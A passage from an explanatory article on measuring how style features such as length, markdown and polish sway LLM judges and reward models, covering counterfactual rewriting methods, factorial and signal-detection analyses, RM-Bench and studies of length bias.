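| Long | 5, 3, 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Short | 5, 5, 3 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Rewriting twice removes the error for long answers, because the facts are missing from both rewrites, but it creates an error for short answers that a single rewrite would have avoided. With equal numbers of long and short answers, both methods give a length effect of 1 when it should be 0.

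Language models do lose content in this way. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models an editing instruction followed by its inverse and measured how much of the original document came back. After one round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 45.6. The documents ran to several thousand tokens and the edits were hard, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again, so models should lose less when rewriting a two-paragraph answer. Still, GPT-4o had the second-lowest score of the 19, and a GPT-4o model did the rewriting for RATE.

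One of Reber and colleagues' examples goes wrong in a similar way. The original answer was a helpful summary, which said that a conversation had focused on treatments for anxiety, specifically medication. Asked to make it unhelpful, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking." Asked to make that helpful again, it wrote a request for more details about the pills. The three versions scored 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040, so double rewriting makes helpfulness appear to lower the score slightly for this answer, while a single rewrite gives an effect of 0.117. The second rewrite failed to restore helpfulness, and cancelling out the rewriter's other changes cannot correct for that. Other rewrites change nothing, which pulls the estimate towards zero. For example, a retelling of a Bible story scored 0.15391 in all three versions.

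Errors that build up with each pass cause a different problem. Belem and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Suppose the second pass adds more confidence, and this raises the evaluator's score by $d$ points. The twice-rewritten version has the feature when we estimate the ATT and lacks it when we estimate the ATU, so the ATT comes out too high by $d$ and the ATU too low by $d$. A gap between the two estimates may therefore come from drift rather than a real difference between the groups. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, which is closer to what double rewriting needs, since the second pass should add little.

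#### An evaluator that reacts differently to clean text

The other assumption fails if the evaluator rewards headings only in well-written answers. Suppose headings add one point to an answer with clean spelling and nothing to an answer with typos, and all the collected answers are full of typos. Adding headings to the original answers would not change their scores. But the rewriter fixes the typos in both versions, so double rewriting gives an estimated effect of one point.

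That figure is correct for clean text but not for the answers in the dataset. Double rewriting always has this limitation because both versions it compares are machine-polished. The difference may be slight for answers that language models wrote, but it could be large for forum posts or student essays, and the rewrites would then provide little evidence of how an evaluator treats headings in the originals.

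### Tests with planted correlations

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they already knew the right answer. Whether a film review starts with a vowel should have almost no effect on a reward model's score, however many typos the vowel reviews contain. As the researchers misspelt a larger share of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of this effect fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near it. The test favoured double rewriting, because GPT-4o corrects typos almost every time, whichever feature it is switching, and that is exactly the kind of error the method removes.

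They then replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, which should respond to whether a review is positive but not to its length. From about 9,000 reviews they built datasets in which the correlation between length and sentiment ranged from zero to perfect, with every positive review long and every negative one short. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of the length effect rose steeply. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and the double-rewrite estimate did not. Most of the improvement came from the first rewrite, and the second added a little.

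In another test, the true effect was unknown but probably positive. Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while increasing the share of helpful answers that were also complex. The naive estimate grew with this correlation, and the double-rewrite estimate was the most stable. A stable estimate can still be wrong, so this test can only expose errors that come from the planted correlation. But anyone can run it on their own data by resampling, without knowing the true effect.

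Double rewriting reduced the estimated effect of length in real reward models so much that Reber and colleagues suggest "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. They compared FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 with a later NCSOFT model, whose developers had tried to correct biases in the older model, including its apparent preference for length. The correction worked well according to the naive estimate. Double rewriting showed a smaller improvement and suggested that the new model might have started to penalise complexity.

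The result for length needs care because GPT-4o was told to change only the length of each answer, which mostly rules out adding facts. An evaluator could be nearly indifferent to GPT-4o's padding and still favour long answers in real data for the extra facts they often contain. The estimate also assumes that shortening and lengthening introduce unrequested changes to the same extent, and the method's assumptions look weakest here.

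### Control rewrites

Other researchers have since taken up RATE, among them Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, who used it to build their test pairs. An alternative is to rewrite the original twice in parallel. One rewrite adds the feature, and a control rewrite rewords the answer but leaves the feature alone. For an answer that lacks the feature, the comparison is

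$$\delta^i_{\text{control}}=R(\text{Re}(y^i,1))-R(\text{Re}(y^i,0)).$$

Each version has been through the model once, so errors that build up over successive passes no longer matter. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) subtracts matched controls in this way for verbosity and emoji, but it compares a reward model's internal representations of the texts rather than its scores. It also trains a separate "artifact" coordinate to capture whatever all the rewrites have in common, which keeps those shared features out of its measures of length or confidence.

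The control has to change about as much text as the rewrite under test. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked models medical triage questions about paraphrased case descriptions. For one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens to 14% when it altered 60%. Without a control of the right size, ordinary sensitivity to wording can be mistaken for a specific bias. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical exam questions when the researchers swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of gender and writing style with matched paraphrases as controls, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

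This criticism applies most strongly to experiments that count changed verdicts. Random changes tend to cancel in an average of signed differences, such as RATE's. Signed measures can also detect effects that counts miss. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in professional biographies, hardly any answers changed. Yet a regression showed that making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5.

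Matched controls don't suit every feature. If a rewrite triples the length of an answer, a paraphrase that keeps the original length can't change as many words. In such cases, it is better to restrict the rewriter from the start. *VoirDire* (2026) sets separate limits on length and word overlap for each feature, and its prompt for shortening reviews lets the model remove only redundancy and filler.

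*LIBERTy* (2026) provides a stricter test of such methods than planted typos. Researchers change one variable in a fully specified causal model, work out what else would change as a result, and have a language model generate the counterfactual text from those values. They can then compare a method's estimate with a reference effect. The language model may still word the two texts differently, so even the reference effect can include some of the model's tendencies in wording.

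### The rewriter's own fingerprint

Those habits are easy to detect. The classifiers in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) identified which model had written a text with very high accuracy. Having another model paraphrase both versions would make the habits harder to detect but would not remove them. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues removed surface cues and paraphrased the texts, and a substantial signal of the original model remained.

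The traces a rewriter leaves in a text matter if the evaluator favours them, which is most likely when the judge is related to the rewriter. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that LLM judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model, which suggests that these traces can sway a judge even when another model has picked them up in training. But in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), an older judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did not rate search results as more relevant after a model from its own family had rewritten them. Relevance ratings leave less room for stylistic preference than ratings of overall quality do, so this result is only modestly reassuring for experiments on style.

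Double rewriting cancels a fixed bonus for familiar prose, since both versions receive it, but not a bonus that grows with the amount of such prose. Suppose a judge related to the rewriter adds 0.01 points for every sentence in the rewriter's voice. If the long version has twelve such sentences and the short version has four, the long version gains an extra 0.08, which the experimenter will count as an effect of length. Tests of jargon and added reassurance carry the same risk, because the rewriter has to write new phrases to add them but only has to delete phrases to remove them.

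As a precaution, researchers can repeat the experiment with rewriters from several model families, including at least one unrelated to the judge. Yang and colleagues list this kind of variation among the standard remedies for a treatment that comes in several versions. If the effect shrinks with an unrelated rewriter, the difference roughly measures the judge's preference for familiar prose. Agreement between rewriters could still reflect habits they share, since the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested came from three companies and all shifted the essays in the same direction. A set of pairs that people rewrote by hand would help detect these shared habits.

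## Crossing right and wrong answers with plain and polished styles

A counterfactual pair starts from one answer, so either both versions are right or both are wrong. An experiment that uses only right answers can measure how much an evaluator rewards polish on them, but not whether polish helps wrong answers pass. Polish might make an error more convincing, or it might lay out the steps so clearly that the error stands out.

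Some researchers have good reason to test only correct answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) crossed two levels of detail with three levels of confidence in AI answers, and kept all the answers correct so that accuracy would not interfere with the effects on people's beliefs. The design can't show whether a confident tone would have moved people as far towards a false belief as towards a true one.

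### The two-by-two design

To find out, the experimenter needs a right and a wrong answer to each question, each in a plain and a polished version. This is the smallest factorial design. Suppose an evaluator sees the answers one at a time and accepts or rejects each, with these invented results:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 30% |
| Polished | 88% | 42% |

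Polish raises acceptance by 8 points for right answers and 12 points for wrong ones, so its main effect is the average, 10 points. The main effect of correctness is 48 points, the average of a 50-point gap among plain answers and a 46-point gap among polished ones. The interaction, which measures how much the effect of polish depends on correctness, is 8 − 12 = −4 points.

A regression gives the same numbers. Let $S$ be 1 for polished answers and $C$ be 1 for right ones, with 0 otherwise:

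$$P(\text{accept})=0.30+0.12\,S+0.50\,C-0.04\,SC.$$

The coefficient 0.12 is the effect of polish on wrong answers alone, not its main effect, because $C$ is 0 for wrong answers. If the analyst had coded right answers as 0, the coefficient would have been 0.08.

The interaction of −4 points suggests that polish makes the evaluator slightly worse at telling right from wrong. A logistic regression would instead give a small positive interaction of about 0.08, because polish multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.83 for right answers and by 1.69 for wrong ones. To choose between the percentage-point and log-odds scales, we need a theory of how the evaluator reaches a verdict.

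### Lower standards or worse judgment

Signal detection theory assumes that each answer gives the evaluator an impression of how likely it is to be right. The impressions vary, with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1. Wrong answers average 0 and right answers average $d'$, called the sensitivity. The evaluator accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

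$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})=\Phi(-\lambda),\qquad P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right})=\Phi(d'-\lambda).$$

Write $z$ for the inverse of $\Phi$, $H$ for the acceptance rate of right answers and $F$ for that of wrong answers. Solving the two equations gives

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad \lambda=-z(F).$$

For plain answers, $d'=0.84-(-0.52)$, or about 1.37 using unrounded values. For polished ones, $d'=1.17-(-0.20)$, or about 1.38 using unrounded values. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the threshold fell from 0.52 to 0.20. On this analysis, polish made the evaluator more willing to accept both right and wrong answers without changing its ability to tell them apart.

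The other polished rows in this table show what could have happened instead:

| Answers | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Sensitivity $d'$ | Threshold $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | 0.52 |
| Polished, same discrimination | 88% | 42% | 1.38 | 0.20 |
| Polished, worse discrimination | 88% | 60% | 0.92 | −0.25 |
| Polished, better discrimination | 88% | 20% | 2.02 | 0.84 |

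Polish raises acceptance of right answers by 8 points in all three cases, so an experiment on right answers alone could not distinguish the cases.

If polish only lowers the threshold for accepting an answer, a developer can compensate by requiring a higher score from polished answers. That adjustment can't restore the ability to spot errors if polish also reduces discrimination. Even a lower threshold does harm if it is left uncorrected. When half of all answers are wrong, errors make up 27% of accepted plain answers and 32% of accepted polished ones. With worse discrimination, errors make up 41% of accepted polished answers.

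The calculation can't show whether polish lowered the threshold or added about 0.3 to every impression, because both would produce the same acceptance rates. It also assumes that impressions of right and wrong answers are equally variable, which four percentages can't test. Collecting confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts would help, because each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold.

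Sensitivity is also hard to estimate precisely. With 100 independent verdicts in each of the four cells, the 95% interval for the change in $d'$ is about ±0.55, so the fall from 1.37 to 0.92 could not be distinguished from no change. With 1,000 per cell, the interval shrinks to about ±0.18.

A judge's threshold for accepting answers can shift with little change in overall accuracy, even when the style of the answers stays the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to very hard exam questions. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the design choices rarely changed accuracy much. But detailed prompts cut the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances by 28.9 percentage points. The judges had the reference answers, so the task was much easier than spotting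 errors unaided.

### An experiment with people

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a factorial experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once, on different questions. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, with the sensitivity those percentages imply:

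| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values are less surprising given that Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The wrong answer was often what participants would have guessed anyway.

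Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, much as a lower threshold for agreeing would. The implied rise in sensitivity, 0.17, is well within its margin of error of roughly 0.3. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, raising sensitivity by about 0.49. Kim and colleagues also found a significant interaction between sources and correctness in their regression.

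The explanations and links add substance as well as style. An explanation contains claims that a reader can check, and three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contained such a contradiction. The links led to real, relevant pages that could help readers check the answers, and participants opened them in about a quarter of the cases.

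### RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench, the best-known factorial test of reward models, from 1,327 prompts: 129 in chat, 441 in safety, 529 in mathematics and 228 in code. For chat, they prompted a model to insert factual errors, and people then checked both the right and wrong answers. For mathematics and code, they had GPT-4o answer each problem several times, then used known solutions or software tests to pick one right and one wrong answer. For safety, the right response is to refuse a harmful request, or to answer a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

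Each right answer and each wrong answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's usual detailed answer with markdown is the most elaborate. GPT-4o then removed the markdown to produce a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that to produce a concise one. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with markdown |
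|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed with markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each cell of this 3×3 matrix holds the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the right answer higher than the wrong one. Easy accuracy averages the three cells in which the right answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy averages the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy averages the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate.

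Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2024 leader, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so on hard comparisons in those domains it usually scored the wrong but more elaborate answer higher.

Signal detection gives a rough estimate of the style effect, assuming that being right and having the more elaborate style each add a fixed amount to an answer's lead. On the $z$ scale, accuracy was 1.23 in the easy comparisons, 0.67 in the normal ones and −0.09 in the hard ones. Being right therefore adds 0.67, the normal accuracy, and the more elaborate style adds almost the same amount, 0.66, which is half the gap between easy and hard. These figures are only approximate because they pool four very different domains.

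High accuracy on hard comparisons does not by itself show that a reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a model that always preferred the plainer answer would score 100% on hard comparisons and 0% on easy ones. One model in the 2024 results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, leaned slightly that way, with 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones. Normal accuracy is a better measure of whether a model can identify the right answer, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy better shows how it responds to style.

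Liu and colleagues also tested a reward model that gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. In mathematics and code, its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. This suggests that the model distinguishes them poorly, a problem that correcting for style would not fix.

#### Scores from 2026

Removing a preference for elaborate answers need not make a reward model better at finding errors. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model, measured how each pair in its training data affected its performance on the RM-Bench splits, and then retrained it with different weights on the pairs:

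| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

On the $z$ scale, the value of the more elaborate style fell from about 0.67 to 0.23, while normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The reward model therefore lost most of its preference for the more elaborate style without getting better at spotting errors. This roughly matched the target Wang and colleagues had set, which was a lower easy score and a higher hard score. A more detailed target raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7. Both versions had weights chosen using RM-Bench results, so their gains on RM-Bench are less impressive. Both also lost accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2.

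*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found the same trade-off in earlier debiasing methods, which consistently improved on the hard comparisons but did worse on the easy ones. The paper's own method avoided much of that decline.

Scores also differ widely by domain. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a generative reward model that averaged 75.7% on RM-Bench, the highest in their comparison. It scored 93.9% in safety but 64.2% in code. Another model in the comparison scored 86.4% in mathematics but 54.2% in chat. The comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores higher.

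#### The concise answers are summaries

RM-Bench treats length as a style feature, but its concise versions leave content out. The right answers average 351 tokens in detailed plain text and 40 in the concise version for chat, and 172 and 25 for safety. Two of the three hard cells compare a concise right answer with a detailed wrong one. An evaluator that chooses the wrong answer there may have failed to detect the error, or may have detected it and still preferred a full answer with one mistake to a single sentence. Shortening a wrong answer can also remove the planted error, leaving an answer that is labeled wrong but contains no error.

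The remaining hard cell, which compares plain text with markdown, should be cleaner because GPT-4o was told to remove the formatting without altering the content. But the right answers in safety average 385 tokens with markdown and 172 without it, a bigger drop than deleting symbols would normally cause, so some content was probably lost too. The summaries are less drastic in mathematics and code, which had the lowest hard accuracy in 2024, so missing content can't easily explain the whole result.

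In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled length more tightly. They had GPT-4o expand a known correct answer into a few sentences and write a wrong counterpart with one planted flaw: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstatement or a missing qualification. Each of the 2,092 pairs also has a polished version within 20% of the original length and a version that pads the wrong answer to about twice its length.

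A judge passes the test of style robustness on a pair only if it picks the right answer in both the plain and the polished version. This stops a consistently wrong judge from counting as robust, but it makes the score depend on accuracy as well as stability across styles. If a judge is right 70% of the time in each style and its errors are independent, it passes on only 49% of the pairs, even though style has no effect on its accuracy.

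Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures, so the full set left little room for differences between them. On 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, robustness to padding differed by 74.1 points between the best and worst judges. Accuracy also varied with the kind of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on these pairs, 89.7%, but when one answer lacked a qualification, it preferred the complete answer only 59.2% of the time.

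Li and colleagues also point out that experimenters can't always build such a test from existing preference data, because people voted on the original texts, style included, and their votes may no longer apply after a rewrite. Restyling is safer when one model wrote both answers and the right choice doesn't depend on taste.

### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted several kinds of flaw in answers to 40 general questions. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of each answer, and the researchers edited those that didn't follow the instructions. Some versions contained minor factual errors, such as invented names, and others contained major ones. For a question about stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Other versions imitated learners of English.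 Each type of answer was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

Crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the versions in pairs. Their choices gave each version an Elo rating, the system that chess uses, in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%:

| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
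| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, poor grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd rated the long answer with several major errors above the short correct answer, and only 10 points above the correct answer in poor English. Cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by 66. GPT-4 preferred an answer with several minor errors to a short correct one, and an answer with several major errors to a correct one with poor grammar.

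The experts, by contrast, rated the answer with major errors far below both the short correct answer and the ungrammatical one. Their ratings are less certain because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, but the 216-point gap between the ungrammatical answer and the one with major errors is hard to dismiss.

Wu and Aji's instructions to the LLM judges listed level of detail among the criteria, and halving an answer removes detail as well as words, so a preference for the longer answer partly follows the instructions. The design also crosses factual errors with length but not with grammar. It can therefore show whether judges penalize bad grammar more than a factual error, but not whether good grammar makes a factual error harder to notice. Testing that would require adding false answers written in poor English.

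### Answers with and without their justification

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also uses a factorial design. Raters judged whether an answer was correct, seeing either the question and answer alone or the model's justification as well. The study tested whether justifications help people catch errors or merely make answers more persuasive.

They sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater who sees only the answer judges it correctly. Within each group, they measure how often raters who see the justification reach the correct verdict. The score, $v_{\text{bal}}$, is the plain average of the four rates:

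$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\,(v_{\text{right, judged right}}+v_{\text{right, judged wrong}}+v_{\text{wrong, judged wrong}}+v_{\text{wrong, judged right}}).$$

The labels apply only to the verdict, not the justification. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything has 90% accuracy but a $v_{\text{bal}}$ of 0.5. Equal weights also keep easy cases from dominating the score.

Nineteen undergraduates who judged answers to competition mathematics problems were correct in 83.6% of cases without the justification and 80.9% with it. Each figure comes from 152 judgments, so the difference is four verdicts and could easily be chance. The result suggests that the justifications didn't help these students much, but it is weaker evidence that they did harm. LLM raters that had to answer immediately were correct in 55.0% of cases without the justification and 84.8% with it, probably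 because it supplied working they hadn't done themselves.

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications in a numbered structure, a professional tone or simpler language, keeping the final answers fixed, and had LLM raters judge the results. On school mathematics problems, every restyling lowered $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.015 to 0.080 for all three models that had written the answers. Simpler language lowered it the most, perhaps because simplifying removed steps where an error would have been visible. On harder mathematics and factual questions, the effects were small and mixed.

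Adding information worked better. On mathematics, a rewrite that pointed out disagreements with the model's other attempts raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083. On factual questions, adding notes from a stronger model's fact-check raised it by 0.026 to 0.086.

Zhu and colleagues also found that training on human preferences seemed to make errors harder to catch. Before preference training, raters who saw one model's justifications caught 71.7% of the wrong answers that had fooled raters without them. After the training, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that smoother prose hid the mistakes. But the training also changes which questions the model gets wrong, and a more accurate model's remaining errors may be harder to detect in any style. Rewriting the same wrong answers in different styles would separate these explanations.

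### Many features at once

A full factorial design soon becomes unwieldy, since varying correctness, length, markdown, tone and citations at two levels each takes 32 versions of every answer. A conjoint experiment instead gives each version a random combination of features and asks evaluators to choose between two versions at a time. The analysis estimates the effect of each feature by averaging over the other features, so no evaluator has to see every combination.

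The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) sets out. Let $\bar Y(a)$ be the average probability that evaluators choose a profile with features $a$. The effect of changing feature $j$ from $\ell_0$ to $\ell$ is

$$\text{AMCE}_j(\ell,\ell_0)=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Y(\ell,A_{-j})-\bar Y(\ell_0,A_{-j})\big],$$

where $A_{-j}$ stands for the other features and the average runs over the combinations that the experimenter chose to show. With independent random assignment, the analyst can estimate it by subtracting the share of plain profiles chosen from the share of polished profiles chosen.

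Like the average treatment effect, the AMCE depends on the mix of answers. Suppose polish adds 8 points for right answers and 12 for wrong ones. Its AMCE is 10 points if half the answers are wrong, but 8.4 if a tenth are wrong. To learn how polish affects judgments of wrong answers, the analyst needs a conditional AMCE, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes as the same calculation with chosen features held fixed. Here, that means using only the wrong answers.

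*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that the AMCE also doesn't measure what most people prefer. If headings raise the chance of choosing an answer by 5 points for 60% of people and lower it by 20 points for the other 40%, the AMCE is −5, although most people like headings. Estimates of interactions can also depend on which level the analyst takes as the baseline, such as hedged or neutral for tone.

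Kim and colleagues used a similar but smaller design, crossing three features of an AI answer and showing one answer at a time. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) crossed right and wrong chatbot answers with different indicators of factual reliability in gardening, mathematics and medicine. Each participant saw only one example and rated the chatbot before and after learning the correct answer. Showing each person one example requires many more participants than a conjoint experiment, in which each person makes several choices.

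*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) used a conjoint experiment to measure how hotels' features affect a language model's recommendations. The study could reliably detect main effects of about 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points, but only larger interactions between a hotel's rating and its number of reviews. Experiments that cross style with correctness have the same limitation. In a balanced two-by-two design, the interaction has about twice the standard error of a main effect, so estimating it as precisely takes about four times as many verdicts.

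## Length: padding, cutting and the effect of longer answers

Length is the easiest style feature to measure but the hardest to change on its own, because the words added to lengthen an answer also have content. They may introduce new claims, spell out steps, digress or repeat earlier sentences, and an evaluator can reasonably like some of these and dislike others.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether language models that screen job applicants favour longer résumés, but they could not reliably change length alone. They had a model lengthen and shorten résumés in three ways, and GPT-5.2 checked whether the two versions of each résumé differed in anything else that might affect the decision. The three length edits passed this check in only 10%, 28% and 48% of pairs, so the researchers dropped them all. Adding or removing the applicant's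 pronouns passed in every pair.

They then went through 40 of the pairs by hand. The longer versions had gained 133 lines of job duties and 58 achievements with figures, such as a 30% cut in downtime. The shorter versions had lost details like these, and in three cases an entire job. A model that preferred the longer résumés might have been choosing the better-qualified applicant.

Zhou and colleagues define length bias as favouring longer answers whose quality is comparable or lower. A test therefore needs extra words that don't improve the answer. One way to add them is repetition. In *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of LLM judges in several languages, a script appends copies of the answer's own sentences. This adds no information and makes the answer strictly worse, so a judge that prefers the longer version must be rewarding length. But hardly anyone writes like that, and a judge that rejects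 repeated sentences may still favour ordinary wordiness.

Having a model elaborate on an answer gives more natural text, but it can be hard to distinguish elaborating on a point from adding a new one. Xu and colleagues asked raters whether wordier versions kept all the key points of the original. When testing the effect of length, it is just as important to check whether the wordier version added any.

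### Padded and cut answers

Soumik tested five LLM judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was padded and 25 in which one was cut. The padding was meant to add no facts, so a judge that tracks quality should declare a tie or slightly prefer the shorter answer, while a judge biased toward length should prefer the longer one. In the cut pairs, both kinds of judge should choose the full answer, and only a judge indifferent to length and quality would choose it about half the time.

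The table gives signed bias scores for the padded pairs, where a positive score means the judge preferred the longer version. The plain prompt asked only for a verdict with reasons. The elaborate prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and marks on five criteria, and the judge saw each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Padded pairs, plain prompt | Padded pairs, elaborate prompt | Full answer preferred to cut one, plain prompt |
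|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

These corrected figures contradict the paper's summary claim that the judges generally prefer concise answers. That claim was left over from an earlier analysis that scored verdicts by an answer's position instead of its length.

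With 50 pairs, only the larger scores are reliable. Llama chose the longer version 22 more times than the shorter one, and Gemini Pro 20 more times. Even if neither judge declared any ties, these leads would be very unlikely by chance. Claude chose the shorter version six more times than the longer one, which would be significant only if the other 44 verdicts were all ties. This is weak evidence of a bias against padding. For comparison, evaluators chose the verbose version 60.1% of the time in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, which corresponds to a signed score of about +0.20.

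Position could also have affected the plain-prompt scores. The longer version came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score +0.36. The elaborate prompt avoided this problem by counting a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. All five judges still leaned towards the longer version, and Claude and GPT-4o did so more than with the plain prompt. The marking criteria may be responsible, since they included completeness and depth of reasoning, which could lead a judge to reward elaboration. But a prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning also raised GPT-4o's score, from −0.04 to +0.26. A preference for length therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

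The cut pairs can't show whether Llama and Gemini favor length or completeness, because either preference would lead them to choose the full answer. The pairs are more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, which showed no preference for padding under the plain prompt but still detected missing content.

A much larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert votes. It measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the judge's verdict, and no judge's correlation exceeded 0.011. The study included all five of Soumik's judges. Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest preference for padded answers in Soumik's study, had a correlation of 0.0011.

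Unlike controlled pairs, the MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation near zero means only that longer answers won about as often as shorter ones. If the longer answers were slightly worse on average, a preference for length could cancel out the difference. Controlled pairs are therefore better evidence on whether length itself affects a judge. The MT-Bench correlations are also oddly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 were at most about half that. The judges saw the same pairs, however, so these are not 21 independent results.

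### More information or just more words

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They split the quality of an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$, as an evaluator $e$ sees it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\;\propto\; D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x).$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues estimated $H$ with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is once the question is known.

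In one experiment, GPT-4 answered 805 questions under various instructions, then judged each answer against its ordinary answer. Pasting the ordinary answer three times in a row added length but no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did even worse. But answers written under an instruction to cover every relevant aspect thoroughly won 65.8% of the time, while those written under an instruction to be brief won 16.0%. Twenty-five people who worked with language models made similar choices, preferring the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%.

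GPT-4 was therefore not just rewarding the number of words. In another test, Hu and colleagues asked for answers within set word limits and compared them with the ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
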